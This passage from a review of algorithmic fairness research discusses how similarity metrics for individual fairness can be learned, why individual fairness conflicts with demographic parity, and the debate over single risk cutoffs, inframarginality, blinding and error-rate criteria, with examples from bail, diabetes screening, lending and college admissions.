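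Ilvento's method needs some numerical distances and error-free comparisons. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) drop both requirements in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. They ask experts only whether person i is more similar to j or to k, and their model allows for mistakes, which are more likely when the two distances are close. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, for example, the model assumes that an expert picks the closer person 73 percent of the time. They then search for the weighting of features, and of combinations of features, that best explains the answers.

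The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on real data about employment, credit card default and diabetes. They trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric and then checked them against the true one. Fairness measured under the two metrics differed by less than 1 percent in every case. However, the "true" metric was a random matrix, and a computer simulated the experts. In the synthetic tests, the simulated experts answered more than 800,000 questions about 120 people, half of all those possible. The experiments show that the method can recover a metric of the assumed form, but not that human judgments follow such a metric or that a panel could provide enough judgments to learn it.

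*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of similarity judgments in graphs, such as networks of academic papers linked by citations, where only some pairs have a known similarity. The method trains a model with a penalty for representing similar items differently, then uses it to predict which other pairs are similar. It adds the most likely pairs, plus some random ones to reach unexplored parts of the graph, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

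On five of six graphs, FairExpand had the best score on a measure weighted 70 percent toward preserving accuracy and 30 percent toward reducing bias. The loss of accuracy varied widely. On a network of co-authors, FairExpand cut the measured inconsistency between similar items by 91 percent, but the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. On the citation network Cora, inconsistency fell by only 27 percent and F1 hardly changed. The researchers calculated similarity from the items' recorded features, again without human judgments, so any bias in those features would have passed into the metric.

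Nguyen and colleagues selected 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had very similar criminal histories, but a model had labelled one high risk and the other low risk. The researchers asked 234 participants whether the different labels were fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

| Information shown | Different labels judged fair |
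|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the researchers still conclude that a similarity metric should include age and sex and ignore race. They justify including age with participants' written comments and legal arguments, including that US courts scrutinise distinctions by age less strictly than those by race or sex. The first row may be more troubling for anyone who hopes to learn a metric, because more than half of the judgments accepted opposite labels for pairs the researchers had chosen as highly similar. Fleisher also worries that a metric learned from human judgments may encode people's implicit biases.

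### Can individual and group fairness hold together?

The Earthmover result shows that individual fairness and demographic parity are compatible when the metric places the groups close together. For groups that are further apart, Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a simple argument that the two conflict. Suppose a model's predictions are distributed differently in two groups, and someone changes them as little as possible to reach demographic parity. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, so two people with the same original prediction can end up with different ones. This violates any Lipschitz condition, because the distance between those two people was 0.

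Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove a stronger version. They show that the adjustment that achieves parity with the smallest squared error violates the Lipschitz condition, however much one scales up the metric, unless parity already held before the adjustment. The same is true of every optimal adjustment that only narrows the gap between groups. Constant predictions would satisfy both requirements, but Xu and Strohmer exclude them as useless.

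They illustrate the adjustment with a college that predicts students' grades. At each percentile, the college averages the men's and women's predictions and assigns that average to both. Suppose the women's predictions are 0.4 grade points higher than the men's at every percentile. Every man's prediction then rises by 0.2 and every woman's falls by 0.2. If a man and a woman both had a prediction of 3.2, his becomes 3.4 and hers becomes 3.0.

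A looser rule can allow this by requiring only that people whose predictions were less than ε apart end up less than δ apart. Xu and Strohmer prove that the optimal adjustment satisfies this rule if it changes no one's prediction by more than (δ − ε)/2. In the example, the rule would have to let students who started within 0.1 of each other end up as much as 0.5 apart. If the college closed only half of the gap between men and women, a limit of 0.3 would be enough.

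Xu and Strohmer see the conflict as one between two ideas of similarity. The parity adjustment treats people alike if they have the same rank within their own group, whereas individual fairness, as usually applied, compares people across the whole population. Dwork and colleagues face a similar choice when they consider changing the metric for affirmative action. Someone has a reason to compare ranks within each group if they think unequal opportunities caused the difference between the groups, but not if they think the scores measure what matters.

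Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, because the same egalitarian beliefs can motivate both. Binns attributes the clash to applying the measures without asking where the unfairness in a particular case originates. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) applies a similar idea by transforming the data to resemble a fairer world, in which features and outcomes no longer depend on the protected attribute. A model trained on the transformed data then satisfies both demographic parity and individual fairness. People must still agree on what that fairer world is, and two applicants with identical original records may still receive different decisions.

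## The case against using these definitions as design rules

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, but leaves open what counts as similar. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, treat people as similar if they are equally risky. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if it helps, and then usually applying one cutoff to everyone. They also argue that enforcing blinding, demographic parity or equal error rates can hurt the groups these conditions are meant to protect. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a journal version with the same title, which covers more definitions and puts more weight on the consequences of each policy.

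### Deriving the cutoff

In a diabetes test, Y = 1 means that the patient has the disease. Let c be the cost of a test, including discomfort and lost time, and b the benefit of early treatment for someone who has diabetes. For a patient with risk r, the expected gain from testing is

r × b − c

This is positive when r > c/b. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is above 2 percent. Testing 1,000 people with a risk of 3 percent costs 1,000 units and finds about 30 cases, each worth 50 units to treat, for a net gain of 500. If their risk is 1 percent, testing them finds about 10 cases, for a net loss of 500.

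The same reasoning applies to bail, where Y = 1 means the defendant would commit a crime if released. The cutoff is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, a court should detain people whose risk is above 50 percent.

Group membership can affect the estimate of r, but it does not appear in the formula for the cutoff. If costs and benefits are the same for everyone, using a separate cutoff for each group can only reduce the total benefit.

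*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) treats the single cutoff as a form of individual fairness in which people are similar if they have the same probability of the outcome. The single cutoff violates the Lipschitz condition, as any hard cutoff does. This hardly matters in the diabetes example, where testing a patient with a risk of 1.9 or 2.1 percent changes their expected welfare by only a twentieth of the test's cost. It matters more in bail, because a defendant at the cutoff is not indifferent between detention and release, even though society as a whole is.

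### Inframarginality

Using a single risk cutoff for everyone usually violates demographic parity and equalized odds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with survey data on about 15,000 US adults, which they use to estimate diabetes risk from age, body mass index (BMI) and race. Medical researchers had recommended screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
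|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes (base rate) | 11% | 9% |
| Screened with a 1.5 percent cutoff (selection rate) | 81% | 69% |
| Screened among people without diabetes (false positive rate) | 79% | 67% |
| Cutoff needed to screen 75 percent of the group | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The single cutoff holds both groups to the same standard, but more Asian Americans are above it. Whether the standard is the same depends on people at the margin, whose risk is close to the cutoff. Selection rates and error rates also depend on people far from it, so they differ whenever the groups' risk distributions differ. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

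Screening 75 percent of both groups would make some members of each group worse off and benefit no patient. Doctors would have to skip Asian Americans with risks between 1.5 and 2.2 percent, who would benefit from the test, and screen White Americans with risks between 1 and 1.5 percent, for whom the test does more harm than good.

The losses are modest, however. Only about 6 percent of each group would get a different decision. A cutoff of 1.5 percent implies that treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. An Asian American with a risk of 2.2 percent who misses the test therefore loses an expected benefit of about half the test's cost, and a White American with a risk of 1 percent who takes it loses about a third.

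The stakes are higher in bail decisions. In data from Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so that courts detain anyone whose risk is at least 25 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that equal false positive rates would require cutoffs of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. (One sentence of their paper swaps the two numbers, which contradicts their conclusion.) Courts would then detain white defendants with risks between 17 and 25 percent and release Black defendants with risks between 25 and 31 percent. If the victims of violent crime mostly live in the offender's community, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

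The 2023 version generalises these examples with a theorem: for almost every combination of continuous risk distributions, no policy that maximises total benefit satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. Exceptions exist but are extremely rare, because even the slightest change in one group's risks breaks an exact equality. The theorem does not establish how large the gap between the groups is or how much total benefit would be lost by closing it.

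A group's error rate can fall while the group becomes worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to charge minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. Suppose courts had been detaining 40 of the 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend. The new charges add 100 low-risk Black defendants who would not reoffend, and the courts release them all. The false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, although the policy has arguably harmed Black residents.

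They also reject the argument by Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates encourage better data. In Broward County, the model predicted about equally well for both groups, ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants. Deliberately making the scores less informative for Black defendants lowered their false positive rate, which matched the white rate once the ranking was right only 57 percent of the time, barely better than chance. This is a strong objection to equalising false positive rates alone, but checking for equalized odds would reveal the manipulation, because the true positive rate for Black defendants also falls.

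### What blinding costs

Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and BMI. A race-blind model therefore underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. When doctors apply a cutoff of 1.5 percent to its scores, they are in effect using a cutoff of 3 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for White patients.

COMPAS scores, which do not take sex into account, have a similar problem. In the 2023 analysis, about 55 percent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65 percent of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that uses one cutoff holds women to a stricter standard. A court that used sex-specific estimates could detain fewer people, especially women, without increasing crime. Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016 because it promotes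 accuracy.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that no policy that ignores the protected attribute maximises total benefit if the attribute adds enough information about risk. But they acknowledge that the loss can be small and that ignoring the attribute has benefits. Doctors or patients might misread race-specific scores as evidence of inherent differences between races, and defendants might lose trust in courts that use different formulas for men and women. The law also sometimes forbids scores that use protected attributes.

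### How a calibrated score can discriminate

The single cutoff requires the best available estimate of risk, which is a stronger condition than calibration. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying (Y = 1) is at least 80 percent. In one neighbourhood, where most applicants are Black, half the applicants have a 90 percent chance of repaying and half have a 50 percent chance. The bank could tell them apart by their income and credit history, but it uses only their address and gives everyone a calibrated score of 0.7. It therefore rejects them all, including the half who meet its cutoff.

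A bank could score loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore other information that predicts repayment. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood repay equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank has still refused creditworthy Black applicants and given up profit to do so. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining. An auditor who saw only scores, race and repayments could not detect it, because the evidence is in the information the bank ignored.

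Poor data can have the same effect without any intent to discriminate. Training the diabetes model on inaccurate ages and BMIs for Asian patients moved its estimates towards the group average of 11 percent. The share of Asian patients above the screening cutoff rose from 81 to 97 percent, yet the scores were still calibrated.

### When people disagree about the goal

In the examples so far, everyone agrees on the costs and benefits. Corbett-Davies and colleagues test whether a fairness condition can settle the matter when people disagree. They simulate a college with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Members of its admissions committee all want students who are likely to graduate and more students from a disadvantaged racial group, but they disagree about how to balance the two. Here Y = 1 means that the student graduates. Because admission can affect graduation, the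 researchers use five causal fairness criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires of the college |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share in each race would have graduated if admitted |
| Principal fairness | Equal admission rates across races among applicants who would have the same outcome if admitted and the same outcome if rejected |
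| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission as if the applicant had belonged to another race, including any effect of race on schooling and test scores |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but only for chosen routes of influence, such as the effect of race on test scores through schooling |

The college could have replaced any policy that satisfied at least one of these criteria with another that admitted a class both more diverse and better prepared, and every committee member would prefer the alternative. Economists call a policy strongly Pareto dominated when an alternative does better on every goal.

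Counterfactual and path-specific fairness did worst, because they allowed only a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. This is because, in this model, a change of race could lead to any test score. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average for the people this applicant might have been in the other group. None of them can have a higher chance, so they must all have the same one. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so everyone must have the same chance. If a change of race instead shifted every score by a fixed amount, other policies would be possible.

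The general theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) and conditional principal fairness, a version of principal fairness that also compares only applicants with the same values of chosen features. For almost every population, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly dominated. The proof relies on the fact that an efficient policy admits the best-prepared applicants within each group, so the only choice is where to set each group's cutoff. With two groups, because the number of places is fixed, setting one cutoff determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds adds two equalities, which this single choice usually cannot satisfy. The appendix extends the argument to ordinary equalized odds.

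Demographic parity and equal false positive rates each impose only one equality, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy them. The researchers say that the theorem's analogue is false for these two criteria and for counterfactual predictive parity, although they prove that policies satisfying the last are dominated in some common situations. Their case against demographic parity is therefore weaker when goals conflict. They can still object that there is no reason to consider the policy with equal rates the best compromise. The better alternatives may also be unavailable in practice, because they can require different cutoffs by race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

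A case study of a medical programme shows that requiring even one equality can worsen results. The programme could enrol about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients, and Y = 1 meant that a patient was among the most expensive tenth. When the programme selected the patients most likely to have high costs, it enrolled 758 who did, and 205 of all those enrolled were Black. Requiring equal true positive rates reduced these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule already selected a larger share of high-cost Black patients than of other high-cost patients. Equalising the rates therefore required a higher threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern reversed, and the constraint increased Black enrolment.

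### Wrong labels, unequal costs and spillovers

The single cutoff also has a weakness in the medical case, because cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients were considerably more likely than white patients with the same predicted cost to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care. Selecting patients by predicted cost therefore directs help to the wrong people, even when the predictions are accurate. Predicting illness may not be enough either, since the programme's estimated benefit was almost unrelated to a patient's number of chronic conditions.

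In bail decisions, courts want to predict crimes but have records only of arrests and convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and describe it as "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Suppose two groups of defendants each have a 30 percent chance of offending, but police arrest 80 percent of offenders in one group and 50 percent in the other. The recorded risks would be 24 and 15 percent. With a cutoff of 20 percent, a court would detain the first group and release the second, although they are equally likely to offend. The scores would also appear calibrated, because calibration would be checked against the same arrest records.

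One suggested remedy for biased outcome data is to predict arrests for violent crime, for which there is less evidence of racial bias than for drug offences. Adding race to the model can correct for biased features, such as past drug arrests, but not for biased outcomes. Requiring equal error rates does not solve this problem either, because error rates are calculated from the same outcome data, which demographic parity does not use.

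The derivation of the cutoff also assumes that each kind of error does the same harm regardless of whom the decision is about. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, which would justify a higher cutoff for parents. A higher cutoff could also be justified for Black defendants if detention does more social harm in their communities. A decision about one person can also affect others. A diverse class may benefit all students, and a lender might use different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. The researchers therefore call the single cutoff a natural starting point but say it does not work in all circumstances.

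Someone must also decide whose costs and benefits count. In medicine, most of them fall to the patient, but in lending, the cutoff that is best for the bank may not be best for society, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias and fairness reflect the interests of decision makers, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change welfare between and within groups. Kasy's criticism applies to the redlining argument, which identifies discrimination partly by the profit that the bank gives up. The proposal is closer to the 2023 version, which recommends weighing the consequences of each policy directly.

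### What unequal error rates can still indicate

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a limited defence of error rates. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is about how to treat them. She prefers the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which suggests how a system weighs the two kinds of mistake. On ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the system appears to give less weight to wrongly detaining a Black defendant than to wrongly detaining a white one.

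Hellman, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel, concedes that this appearance is misleading, because differences in base rates also change the ratio. She still regards unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, because the outcome data may be biased or the system may be compounding an earlier injustice. For example, people who attended worse schools may have left early, and their lack of education may then count against them in the model. An unequal ratio also strengthens the case for paying to improve the data. Hellman's favoured remedy is to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which other features matter for whom, so she too opposes strict blinding.

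*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a case in which unequal rates involve no unfairness. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads (Y = 1), and enters one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
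| Land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, including Hellman's ratio, and satisfies only calibration. The base rates are equal, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the violations. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

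The coin example is a good argument against treating equal error rates as a requirement, but it does not refute Hellman's position. Hedden allows that a violation may be some evidence of unfairness, with a strength that depends on the circumstances. People in his example are assigned to rooms at random, whereas race affects which schools people attend and how closely the police watch them, so Hellman's reasons for investigating apply to COMPAS and not to the coins. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system. It concludes, however, that the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the criteria might be necessary for some of them.

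Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that helps to show what the disagreement is about. In their view, a decision rule is unfair if it gives different statistical prospects of benefit or harm to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If actual repayment justifies a loan, the principle leads to equal opportunity. If a low risk of default at the time of the decision justifies it, equally risky applicants should have the same chance of a loan, as they do under a single cutoff.
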